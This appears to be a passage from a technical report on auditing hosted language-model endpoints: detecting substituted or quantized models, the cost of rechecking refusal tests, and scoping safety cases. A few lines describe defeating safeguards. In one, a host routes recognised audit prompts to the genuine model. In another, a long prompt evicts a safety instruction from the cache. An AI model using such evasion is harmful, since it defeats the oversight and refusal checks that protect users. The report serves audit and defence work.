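That is partly reassuring, because the refusal experiments also found little effect from 8-bit weights. But the prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations. If a change affected only answers to harmful requests, the responses to these prompts would look the same and the endpoint would pass the audit. An evaluator who cares about refusals should include harmful requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, with AdvBench and JailbreakBench as well as mathematics and science questions. It also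 warns that passing the text-agreement test doesn't certify an endpoint, since the result holds only for the prompts in the sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed at all three resellers on a set of competition mathematics problems.

### Allowing for honest differences

A host can honestly differ from the reference configuration by choosing a different temperature, adding a system prompt, or penalizing words that have already appeared. Mei and colleagues found that even the developer of Qwen applies such a penalty on its own endpoint. An auditor who accepts only one reference configuration will therefore accuse honest hosts, but accepting many makes dishonest hosts harder to catch.

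The second problem was severe. Mei and colleagues raised the thresholds of the text-agreement and rank tests until both accepted 16 to 18 honest configurations. They then simulated a host that secretly answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected the substitution in the main comparison. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests and were proposing a rival, and neither test was designed for such a broad definition of honesty. Still, the result explains why a test that does well in a laboratory can do badly on a market of real hosts.

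Their alternative uses the fact that an honest setting shifts all responses together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs the claimed model on each returned text and calculates how surprising every token is. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. For a response, the score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

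where s is the surprise of token t, H is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σ² is its variance. For example, a 30-token response with an expected surprise of 1 and a variance of 1 per token has an expected total of 30 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. If its actual total is 50, its score is about 3.7.

The auditor doesn't know the host's temperature, so the method picks the one that brings the batch's total score closest to zero. It then counts the responses that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations would produce. In one of the four settings, the limit was seven out of 200. Of the 37 listed endpoints, 26 appeared to be run plainly and honestly, and none of these set off an alarm in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. When 10% of requests went to a substitute model, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13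 of the 16 combinations of substitute and setting. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model.

This tolerance is a drawback for someone who wants to learn the precision. Mei and colleagues count FP8 and 4-bit integer weights as honest configurations, so the method is designed to pass them. It also rarely flagged endpoints with 4-bit floating-point weights when responses were short. A pass therefore suggests that the host is probably running the model it names, but doesn't identify the precision.

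### Fingerprints from very short answers

Other methods rely on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, each model gives some numbers more often than others, in a pattern that differs between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) built fingerprints of 165 models from ten such tasks in four languages, at an average cost of $0.21 per model. To verify an endpoint, the auditor compares its answers with a fingerprint from a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own API.

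With all forty combinations of task and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of others. With only eight combinations, or about 120 one-token requests, the rate was 10.6%. These rates are acceptable for choosing which hosts to examine further but too high for a public accusation, since even at 7.3% an audit of 100 honest hosts would wrongly reject about seven.

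In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask models for random digits and coin flips and train a classifier on the responses. Before contacting the suspect endpoint, they use trial data from known models to calculate how many requests the audit will need. For pairs of models that the method could tell apart well enough, it detected substitution with an average power of 0.85 when 30% of requests went to a substitute.

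Both studies also compared hosts that offered the same model. Bruckner found that 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than the test allows for a genuine match. Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of 15 and attributed the differences to quantization and low-level software. These shares, like Gao's 11 of 31, aren't estimates of how many hosts cheat, because the studies used different models and thresholds and differed on what counts as honest variation rather than a deviation. A finding about refusals or probes may still need to be tested separately on two honest hosts if they use different number formats.

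### Replaying the random choices

An auditor learns much more if the host shares its random seed. To sample a token, many engines add random noise to each candidate's score and choose the highest total. The seed is a starting number that determines all of this noise. An auditor who knows it can add the same noise on a trusted copy of the model, and both systems should then pick the same token nearly every time.

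Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, score each token by how far the auditor's preferred candidate beats the one the host returned:

$$\text{divergence}=\text{total of the auditor's token}-\text{total of the host's token}$$

Both totals come from the auditor's copy. If that copy gives "cat" 5.2 and "dog" 5.1, and the host returned "dog", the divergence is 0.1, which rounding differences could explain. A divergence of 3 would point to a different model or setting. Honest systems matched on more than 98% of tokens, so a few hundred tokens are enough to notice a systematic difference. The method distinguished 4-bit weights from the reference almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

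It is also the only method here with a reported result for the cache. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reliably detected an FP8 cache within a few thousand tokens, even when the host and auditor used different graphics processors. For a larger Qwen model, differences between processors hid the smallest change in the comparison, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Comparing activations instead of text revealed 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but the host has to send compressed activations along with its answers.

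An outsider testing an open-weight model can avoid needing a seed by setting the temperature to zero. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. The method still requires the weights, so only the developer of a closed model, or someone with the developer's permission, can use it on that model.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Size of one audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sample responses from a trusted copy or endpoint | About 250 responses from each side |
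| Zhu and colleagues | The weights, to generate and score local responses | 100 requests and 10,000 local responses |
| Mei and colleagues | The weights, to score the returned text | 200 requests, under $0.16, and 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU |
| Bruckner | A fingerprint from a trusted endpoint | About 120 one-token requests for a rough check |
| Zhang and colleagues | Responses from a trusted endpoint and likely substitutes | Depends on the models, and fixed in advance |
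| Karvonen and colleagues | The weights, and a shared seed or a temperature of zero | 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, thousands for an FP8 cache |

None of these tests needs log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Some other methods do, but many commercial endpoints don't return them.

### Closed models and long conversations

For a closed model, an outsider's best reference is usually the developer's own API. Comparing a reseller's responses with the API's can reveal a substituted model, and comparing the API's current responses with last month's can reveal a change. Neither comparison shows whether the model being served is the version evaluated in the system card. A developer could make that check possible without releasing weights by publishing a few hundred sampled responses from the evaluated system, with the prompts and settings. Outsiders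 could then use those responses as the reference in Gao and colleagues' test.

Researchers who use hosted models in their studies have the same difficulty. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that papers relying on such models include a small set of repeatable checks, among them checks on refusals. Anyone who later repeats the study could then see whether the model's behaviour had changed.

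Cache eviction is a bigger gap in these tests because the exchanges were short. The simulated audits of quantized models used short prompts or short responses, with limits of 30 or 50 tokens, and the longest responses in Mei and colleagues' study had at most 400. A host that trims caches only in long conversations would trim nothing in these exchanges, so its endpoint could pass every test and still lose an instruction fifty pages into a document. To look for eviction from outside, an auditor would have to measure how often the endpoint still follows an early instruction at the end of a very long prompt, and compare that rate with a full-cache copy's. Even a large difference could have another cause, such as the host silently cutting off long inputs.

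A host that knows what to look for also has little reason to fear detection by these tests. Zhu and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could recognize an auditor's unusual prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Their test uses everyday prompts for this reason, but they haven't tried it against a host that knows the method.

### Faults that providers found in their own systems

Providers' own reports of faults are some of the clearest evidence that serving software changes a model's answers. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a fault that had gone undetected for weeks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, it kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code. A safety test of the same weights on working software would not have revealed the problem.

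Anthropic published another account in April 2026, about its programming tool Claude Code. According to tianpan.co's *Silent Quantization* (2026), three overlapping changes had made the tool's output measurably worse for weeks before the company traced and reversed them. Anthropic had not announced any of the three as a change to the model. *Silent Quantization* is a second-hand summary on a personal blog, and it notes that the episode wasn't about quantization.

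Hosts of open-weight models have had similar trouble. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared how versions of the model hosted by other companies used tools such as search and code execution. Some scored only 61–72% on a rough measure of similarity to Moonshot's reference. Users of the programming assistant Roo Code asked for a way to avoid hosts that serve quantized models because heavy quantization had garbled Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters.

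These cases concern quality, and none of the accounts reports a change in refusals. They matter for safety findings because the providers didn't know about the faults at first. If Anthropic had published its full configuration in the summer of 2025, the document would have described the system it meant to run rather than the faulty one it was running. So even with full disclosure, outsiders would still need to test the live endpoint.

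### Should providers disclose more?

Providers have commercial reasons for secrecy. How a company rounds weights and manages its cache affects the cost of each answer, and rivals could copy a good method or use the details to estimate the company's margins. Terms of service reflect the same concern. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard restrict benchmarking or the development of competing products in ways that could discourage outside tests. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among the reasons. Cohere had the highest percentage score for transparency, yet its terms prohibit benchmarking outright.

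Security is a better reason for withholding some details than others. A precise description of a safety filter could help an attacker get around it, and logs of individual requests could expose what users wrote. An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from learning that a model has 8-bit weights, but one who knew the cache's eviction policy might write a long prompt that pushes a safety instruction out of the cache.

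One practical objection to announcing every change publicly is that changes are frequent. *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (Skelton, 2026), published by the cloud host DigitalOcean, describes platforms that continually switch quantization levels, upgrade engines and move traffic between machines to stay competitive. A public notice for each change would cost money, and few users would read it. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a change calls for disclosure or a new evaluation, but they expect companies to resist these rules because they would add costs, invite audits and reduce flexibility.

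Abraham and Bucknall reply that Together AI and Replicate already disclose precision and file hashes, so other companies are choosing not to. These examples show that disclosure is technically possible, but they are weaker evidence about its commercial cost, because both hosts offer open-weight models that anyone can download and measure. A developer of a closed model may reveal more than these hosts do by stating the model's precision.

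Disclosing details to an auditor in confidence would meet much of the competitive and security objection. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one such arrangement in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. A trusted auditor gets access to the models once, before deployment, and trains a small add-on for each model that makes the model favour certain words in the summaries of its reasoning. Only the auditor knows which words. The auditor can later check a published summary for the pattern without seeing the company's logs or internal systems.

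As designed, the scheme verifies which model wrote the summary. It doesn't prove that the same model wrote the answer, and it treats a 4-bit copy as the same model, so it would not by itself establish the served configuration. A confidential arrangement for that purpose would also need a list of the settings and a record of later changes, because a single briefing would be out of date after the next engine upgrade. The public would have to rely on the auditor's word.

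An auditor who had the weights, the settings and the random seeds could also use Karvonen and colleagues' method on a closed model, which outsiders can't do. If the host had changed the precision without recording it, or if a fault like Anthropic's had gone unnoticed, the replayed tokens would stop matching the original output.

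## What rechecking costs and how to choose what to recheck

An auditor who gets a host's full list of settings will probably find several configurations on it. A hypothetical host that offers one model in three weight formats and three cache formats, with or without eviction, on two software stacks, and with speculative decoding on or off would have 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 configurations. A second chat template would double that number, and an upgrade to one of the two software stacks would change 36 of the 72. The host needs to check only the configurations it uses, but that set can change from week to week.

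### Compute, expert time and access

The compute needed to recheck a short refusal test on a small open-weight model is affordable. Xu and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on one GPU to generate their baseline answers. Repeating that in 72 configurations would take about 108 GPU-hours, or $432 at the $4 per hour that Verma assumes for an NVIDIA H100.

Tests in which models carry out long tasks with tools cost far more. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of safety in systems of several models, reports that an average run of 50 coding samples cost $40.76, including $39.49 in API fees. If the cost per sample were the same in every configuration, running 300 samples in each of 72 configurations would cost about $17,600. The whole study cost about $7,974, and repeating it 72 times would cost roughly $574,000.

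Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for comparing nine models on nine benchmarks, with a single run of each combination. Running each combination eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen dramatically, while the cost of running benchmarks has stayed constant or risen.

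The price also depends heavily on the model. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, a general-purpose model typically uses 6 to 13 million input tokens and 0.5 to 1.5 million output tokens. At the prices Hugging Face quotes, that costs $0.80 to $1.90 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and $128 to $308 for Claude Opus 4.1. The models that play the user and judge the answers cost extra.

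Expert time can be a greater burden than compute. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), which evaluated mental-health conversations, needed about 125,000 model calls, but its most resource-intensive part was 218 hours of human evaluation. Some of those hours went to writing a manual and training the reviewers, which a recheck wouldn't have to repeat.

Interpretability work probably divides in a similar way. Finding a circuit or naming features takes expert time once, while rerunning a fixed probe mostly takes compute, unless the result changes and an expert has to find out why. Processing one text at a time uses compute less efficiently than ordinary serving does. Verma estimates GPU costs of $7.96 per million output tokens for requests run one at a time and $0.063 for requests run in large, continually refilled batches.

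Outside testers also need access, and some now have days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A tester with a few days can't work through 72 configurations, even if each run costs little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit of a leading AI company could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one with continuous access and specialized verification could cost several million dollars a year.

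### How many requests a paired test needs

A paired test sends the same requests to both configurations and compares the answers one by one. Suppose the served model refuses all of n requests that the reference configuration refused. If the true refusal flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

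$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Requests without a flip | Upper limit on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With even one flip, the evaluator needs 473 requests to keep the limit at 1%. The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, and 300 rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 separate ones.

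Testing 72 configurations with 300 requests each takes 21,600 answers, but each limit then has a 5% chance of being wrong. With a simple correction, 95% confidence that all 72 limits are right requires about 724 requests without a flip in each configuration, or about 52,000 answers in total.

To detect a net fall in refusals, the evaluator has to count changes in both directions. Let c be the share of requests whose outcome changes either way, and d the share lost minus the share gained. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of requests is roughly

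$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,c}{d^2}$$

If the served model stops refusing 6% of requests and starts refusing another 4%, then c is 0.10, d is 0.02 and the test needs about 1,960 requests. If those figures are 3% and 1%, the net fall is the same but the test needs only 784 requests, because fewer changes cancel out. Comparing separate sets of requests would take much larger samples, about 6,500 requests per set for refusal rates of 80% and 78%.

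### Ordinary variation

Some flips would occur even if the host changed nothing. Larsen reports an average flip rate of 7.8% between runs at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. Selecting requests because the model refused them once makes flips harder to interpret. A borderline request that the model refuses 60% of the time can enter the test set after one refusal, then has a 40% chance of counting as a lost refusal on the next run.

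The evaluator needs to run the reference configuration more than once. Suppose it refuses 300 requests in its first run and answers nine of them in its second, while the served configuration answers twelve of them. The difference of three is well within chance. Without the second reference run, the evaluator would have attributed all twelve changes to the served configuration.

Runs still need repeating under deterministic settings. Pape and colleagues ran each setup with twelve random seeds at temperature zero. On 198 difficult science questions, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 71.72% every time in the reference software. In vLLM, its score averaged 69.28% and varied by about 2.6 points. Repeats measure the variation within each engine, but they don't remove a consistent difference between the two.

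Larsen estimates that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, while ten or more runs classify them with 98% reliability. An evaluator could use ten reference runs to separate the requests that the model refuses every time from the borderline ones. Zero flips is a reasonable standard for the first group. For the borderline group, the evaluator should compare how often each configuration refuses over several runs. Dropping the borderline requests would simplify the test but remove the requests that small errors are most likely to flip.

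### Rare and severe failures

A flip rate is an average over the requests tested, so it can hide a failure on a rare topic. Suppose one in a thousand requests concerns biological weapons and the served model no longer refuses any of them. The overall flip rate would be 0.1%. A random sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of containing none on that topic, and a sample of 3,000 would contain about three. But testing 300 requests on that topic alone would reveal the failure.

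*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, separates harms that can reasonably be priced from severe ones that can't. It sets a maximum probability for each severe harm, so that savings elsewhere can't offset it. Rechecking can follow the same approach by setting a limit for each severe kind of request and choosing the sample size to match, with 300 targeted requests for a limit of 1% or 3,000 for 0.1%. The requests should also include the situations most likely to fail in the configuration under test, such as a prohibition placed early in a conversation before the host trims the cache.

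### Integral probability boundaries

An evaluator may be able to bound how far a safety score could have moved without scoring any answers from the served model. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, start from the probabilities that two configurations give to the same answers. Let Q be the distribution of answers in the evaluated configuration and P the distribution in the served one. A metric gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the model complied with a harmful request. The original audit gives the average score under Q.

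A simple bound uses the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. Suppose the answers fall into three groups:

| Group of answers | Evaluated configuration | Served configuration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 86% | 0.96 |
| B | 9% | 10% | 1.11 |
| C | 1% | 4% | 4 |

Group B gained 1 point and group C gained 3, so the distance is 4 points. If the audit found harmful answers 0.5% of the time, then under the simple bound the rate in the served configuration could be anywhere from 0% to 4.5%.

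That range is wider than necessary, because answers that made up 0.5% of the total can't gain 4 points here. In the worst case, all the harmful answers are in group C, which became four times as likely, and the harmful rate rises to 2%. In the best case they are all in group A, and the rate falls to about 0.48%. An integral probability boundary gives this worst case for every possible audited rate α:

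$$g(\alpha)=\max\{\text{average score under }P:\ \text{average score under }Q\le\alpha\}$$

The maximum applies to every metric with scores between 0 and 1, including metrics that nobody has written yet. A matching lower bound gives the smallest possible score.

To estimate the upper boundary, the evaluator follows four steps:

1. Generate n answers with the evaluated configuration and record their probabilities.
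2. Pass the same prompts and answers through the served configuration once and record the probabilities it gives them.
3. Divide each served probability by the evaluated one, and sort the ratios from largest to smallest.
4. For an audited rate of k/n, add up the k largest ratios and divide by the sum of all n. The result is the estimated upper limit.

With 200 answers and an audited rate of 1%, the upper limit is the sum of the two largest ratios divided by the sum of all 200. Calculating it requires token probabilities from both configurations, but no new text from the served model and no judge.

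Kulynych and Asoodeh tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their reference was the 16-bit model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, with answers of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1. They compared it with three versions in vLLM: an ordinary deployment, FP8 and 4-bit AWQ. They took 100 or 200 harmful requests from each of three collections.

The intervals were fairly narrow for the ordinary vLLM deployment, staying within 5 percentage points of the audited rate on one collection, StrongREJECT. They were wide for both quantized versions. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest auditing a model again when its interval is wide. They report no error bars for this test.

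Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a provider tolerates compliance with up to 5% of harmful requests and the audit found 2%. An interval of 1% to 4% supports keeping the finding, but with an interval of 0.2% to 30%, the provider still has to run the refusal test.

The method counts every change in wording, and small changes in each token's probability multiply over a long answer, so wide intervals don't necessarily mean the model is less safe.

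An estimate with a narrow interval can also be wrong, because all the sampled answers come from the evaluated configuration and would not include a new kind of harmful answer that only the served model gives. The method's accuracy guarantee assumes that no ratio exceeds some limit B, and its margin of error grows with B. With 200 answers, 95% confidence and a B of only 2, the margin is 0.27 times a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give, so the intervals in this test are better treated as estimates than as guarantees.

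The method only covers metrics computed from text, so it can't show that a probe still reads the model's activations correctly. It could also miss cache eviction, because a single pass over the prompt and answer may process everything before the software trims the cache. To detect eviction, the evaluator would have to make the served configuration score the answer token by token with the trimmed cache.

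### Four policies

A host with 72 configurations has four main ways to decide what to retest:

| Policy | Configurations to test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 72 | Costs rise quickly, and chance produces false alarms |
| Rerun on the most compressed setting | 4 | A milder setting may be less safe |
| Screen, then rerun | 9 in the screen below, then those that look different | The screen may miss a failure |
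| Argue equivalence | None beyond those that support the argument | The argument may overlook a change |

Rerunning everything is reasonable for an automatic refusal test that costs little to run. But even if no configuration differs from the reference, 72 tests at the 5% significance level will produce three or four false alarms on average, so the evaluator needs to repeat any apparent failure with new requests before acting on it.

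Testing just the most compressed setting is enough only if harm grows steadily with compression. Most models in Xu and colleagues' experiments did eventually lose many refusals as cache precision fell, but harm often doesn't follow this pattern. Leakage of system prompts rose with the share of evicted entries and then fell, and Mixtral-8x7B lost more refusals with 20 layers rounded than with all 32. Rounding Llama-3.2-3B's weights to 4 bits made it comply with fewer jailbreaks. In Kulynych and Asoodeh's test, the 4-bit model's compliance on HarmBench was close to the lower end of its interval, so the most compressed version was apparently more cautious there.

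Some settings can't be ranked by compression, so the table lists four configurations for this policy: the two software stacks, each with and without speculative decoding. Pape and colleagues found that changing only the engine moved one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks by 8.9 points at the same precision. They also found no numerical optimization that consistently raised or lowered benchmark scores. Switching off prefix caching, which reuses stored data for a repeated start of a prompt, raised the same model's score on 198 science questions by 3.54 points in one engine (a net change of seven answers) and lowered it by 0.51 points in another (a net change of one answer).

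The most compressed setting is still worth testing to find failures, but neither a pass nor a failure there shows whether the milder settings would pass.

A screen can cover more ground with few runs. The nine configurations below include every possible pair of values for the five settings at least once, so the screen includes any two-setting combination that causes harm:

| Run | Weights | Cache | Eviction | Software | Speculative decoding |
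|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 16-bit | 16-bit | Off | Evaluator's | Off |
| 2 | 16-bit | 8-bit | On | Host's | Off |
| 3 | 16-bit | 4-bit | On | Host's | On |
| 4 | 8-bit | 16-bit | On | Host's | Off |
| 5 | 8-bit | 8-bit | Off | Host's | On |
| 6 | 8-bit | 4-bit | On | Evaluator's | On |
| 7 | 4-bit | 16-bit | On | Host's | On |
| 8 | 4-bit | 8-bit | On | Evaluator's | On |
| 9 | 4-bit | 4-bit | Off | Host's | Off |

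With 300 requests per run, the nine runs take 2,700 answers instead of 21,600. If the model refuses fewer requests in run 8, the evaluator changes one setting at a time to find the cause. The nine runs can miss harm that appears only when three particular settings are combined, or harm that another setting in the same run cancels out. A host should therefore also test the configuration that handles the most requests, if it isn't among the nine.

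Other quick checks can help decide what to test further, but they don't replace that testing. They include the 35-minute diagnostic for a rounded cache, Duan's predictions of which probes will fail, and the width of a probability boundary.

Screening also saves less compute for rare failures than benchmark research might suggest. Hugging Face describes work that cut the compute for a large test suite by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another project cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%, which is small enough to rank models but too large to show that a flip rate is below 1%. Tests with agents could be reduced only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

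Arguing equivalence works best for a narrow change with a known effect. Speculative decoding with the standard acceptance rule is a good candidate, because by design it changes only the speed. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the actual difference is smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because even fifty requests without a flip are compatible with a flip rate of almost 6%.

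Arguments that two settings are equivalent can fail in unexpected places. Ollama added a start-of-text token even in raw mode, and when Pape and colleagues removed it, Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score rose by 8.34 points. Verma studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. AWQ quantization left the router's weights untouched, but the router's first choice still changed 31% of the time because its input activations had changed.

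### When the engine doesn't expose activations

Refusal tests need only text, but probes, autoencoders and ablations need to read or change a model's intermediate results. Software built for speed may not allow this, because it may merge several steps and discard the results between them, or replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations (a CUDA graph) with no place to insert a measurement.

Switching off these optimizations can change what the evaluator is trying to measure. In Pape and colleagues' experiments, disabling CUDA graphs changed nothing in several settings but changed science scores by up to 1.52 points in others. In Verma's experiments, changing only the attention code within one engine changed the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

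As a workaround, the evaluator can load the quantized weights into research software, emulate the host's cache there (for example, by using an attention mask to mimic eviction), and check the emulation against the real engine. Matching next-token probabilities are evidence that the emulation is accurate, but they don't prove that every activation matches. The evaluator should say when a result comes from emulation. Alternatively, the host can add a measurement point to its own engine and check that turning it on doesn't change the output.

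### What a run record must contain

All these comparisons require knowing exactly how the original study ran the model, which researchers often don't report. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight language models locally. Of the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the software that ran the model. Of the 6,098 with code on GitHub, about 63% specified the software environment.

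Verma describes a run record that links each result to the conditions that produced it. The table combines the main fields with those that trimmed caches and interpretability tools require:

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact revisions of the weights and tokenizer, quantization method and calibration data |
| Input | Hash of the chat template, system prompt, identity and order of the requests |
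| Software and hardware | Engine version, container image, driver, attention code, type and number of GPUs |
| Number formats | Formats of weights, activations and cache, with the scaling scheme |
| Cache policy | Eviction rule, compression ratio, timing, protected tokens, prefix caching |
| Generation | Temperature, seed, length limit, stopping rules, batching, speculative decoding and its acceptance rule |
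| Scoring | Judge and its version, scoring prompt, exclusions, raw answers and the score of each |
| Internal findings | Layer, token position, the exact probe or autoencoder, alarm threshold, ablation method |

Verma recommends creating the record before the run and automatically rejecting any record that gives a changeable label such as "main" instead of a fixed revision. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee identical text, because reproducing the text may also require the order in which requests arrived, how the engine batched them and what its cache contained at the start. For a hosted model, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model identifier, the date and all request settings. For a router, they also recommend recording the host that answered each request.

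Publishing the answers matters as much as publishing the settings, because a paired test compares individual answers. If a developer publishes only a refusal rate, a host has to rerun the reference configuration before it can count flips. With the original answers and their scores, the host could spend the money for that rerun on repeated runs or another configuration.

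## Proposals to include the served configuration in a safety case

A developer with complete run records still has to explain what they show about the system that answers users. A safety case is the natural place for that explanation because it concerns a system's safety in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The served configuration is part of that context, but an author can easily overlook it.

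### A small safety case and its missing step

Suppose a developer wants to show that its service rarely helps with one dangerous kind of request. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The service answers at most 1% of these requests |
| Evidence | In a test, the model refused all 300 requests of this kind |
| Argument | The test requests resemble those that users will send, the scorer recognizes refusals, and 300 refusals out of 300 put the upper limit at 1% with 95% confidence |

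The safety case makes a claim about a service using evidence from a model in its evaluated configuration. The argument covers the requests, the scoring and the statistics, but it also depends on the unstated premise that the service answers no more of these requests than the tested model did. If the test used a 16-bit cache and the service uses an FP8 cache, the case contains no evidence for that premise.

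Stating the premise can change the result. Suppose the developer shows, with 95% confidence in each limit, that the tested model answers at most 1% of requests and that the served configuration has a refusal flip rate of at most 1%. The service might then answer up to about 2% of requests, 1% because the tested model would have answered them and 1% because of lost refusals. But there is only 90% confidence that both limits hold. For 95% confidence overall, each limit rises to about 1.2% and the total to 2.4%.

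But if the developer measured the flip rate by sending the same 300 requests to the served configuration, and the model refused them all, that result directly supports the original 1% claim. A separate equivalence argument is therefore useful mainly for findings that take a lot of work to repeat, such as long agent tests or circuit analyses. The argument is weakest for circuit analyses, because a model can give the same answers through a different mechanism.

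The missing premise matters more for some arguments than for others. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: that a model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, and that credible AI advisors vouch for it. An inability argument usually still holds for a compressed model, because rounding and eviction tend to reduce what a model can do. It can fail if the host gives the model more tools or more time to reason than the evaluator did.

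*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that the policies call for evaluations that elicit a model's full capabilities. Testing at full precision suits that purpose, because the result is meant to be an upper bound on capability. It is less suitable for testing safeguards, such as refusals or a probe that triggers an alarm, because compression can make the system less safe than it appeared in the test.

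### Three possible scopes

A safety case can cover the weights alone, one exact configuration, or a tested range of configurations. The sample claims below all concern the same kind of dangerous request.

| Scope | Sample claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | These weights answer at most 1% of the requests, and no serving option we use raises that share by more than half a point | One option in use that raises it further |
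| One exact configuration | The system described in this run record answers at most 1% of the requests, and we will retest after any change | A live setting that differs from the record, or a change without a retest |
| A tested range | With 8-bit or 16-bit weights, a 16-bit or e4m3 cache, no eviction and conversations of up to 32,000 tokens, the service answers at most 1% of the requests, and we will not serve outside these limits | A combination within the limits that fails, or evidence that the provider has exceeded them |

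A single counterexample, such as the refusals that Qwen-2.5-7B lost with an e5m2 cache, defeats a safety claim scoped to the weights alone. That scope is appealing because one study would serve every host, but a case that identifies the weights by their hash also doesn't cover an 8-bit copy, which has a different hash.

Limiting the claim to one exact configuration gives the closest match between test and service, but the match is never perfect because batch size changes with traffic and slightly affects rounding. The author therefore has to list the variations that count as the same configuration. A software fault like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would invalidate the claim even if the recorded configuration had not changed, so this scope requires regular checks of the live system as well as a retest after every planned change.

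A tested range lets engineers switch between settings without a new safety review. Harm doesn't always grow steadily with compression, so the range should normally be a list of tested values, not everything between two tested ends. The provider also needs to screen combinations of settings.

Under heavy load, a provider that has promised not to evict cache entries must pay for more machines or make users wait. Software can enforce the promise by not starting when a setting is outside the promised limits. Without such enforcement, users may be served under settings that the evaluators didn't test.

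For most commercial services, a range of settings seems best, because hosts change settings often and refusal tests take little enough compute to run on several combinations. A provider might still tie part of the case, such as a misuse probe, to one exact configuration, because the probe's alarm threshold depends on the distribution of scores, and use a range for the refusal tests.

### Attaching claims to configurations automatically

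Updating any of these cases by hand would be slow. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes storing each safety claim in a form that deployment software can read. A claim has six fields: the property, a plain description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field contains a cryptographic hash of the tested file and a link to the test logs. The context field lists the conditions under which the claim holds.

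In Zhao's example, an image classifier has a robustness score of 0.85, and the context field lists the model architecture, the dataset and the PyTorch version. A claim about refusals could use that field to record the cache format, eviction rule and chat template. Recording the cache settings would be essential because the file's hash doesn't cover them.

When engineers transform one file into another, a propagation rule turns the old claim into a new one:

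$$F'=f_{\text{prop}}(F,T)$$

F is the original claim, T is the transformation and F′ is the claim about the result. In Zhao's example, a dataset is certified as free of personal information. Training introduces a risk that the model memorizes its data, so a yes-or-no certificate is no longer enough. The rule replaces it with a measured score for resistance to memorization.

For quantization, a propagation rule would have to predict a model's refusal rate at 4 bits from its rate at 16 bits. The experiments on quantized weights produced no formula for this, and even the direction of the change differed between models. For most serving changes, the only dependable method is therefore to rerun the test and record the new value.

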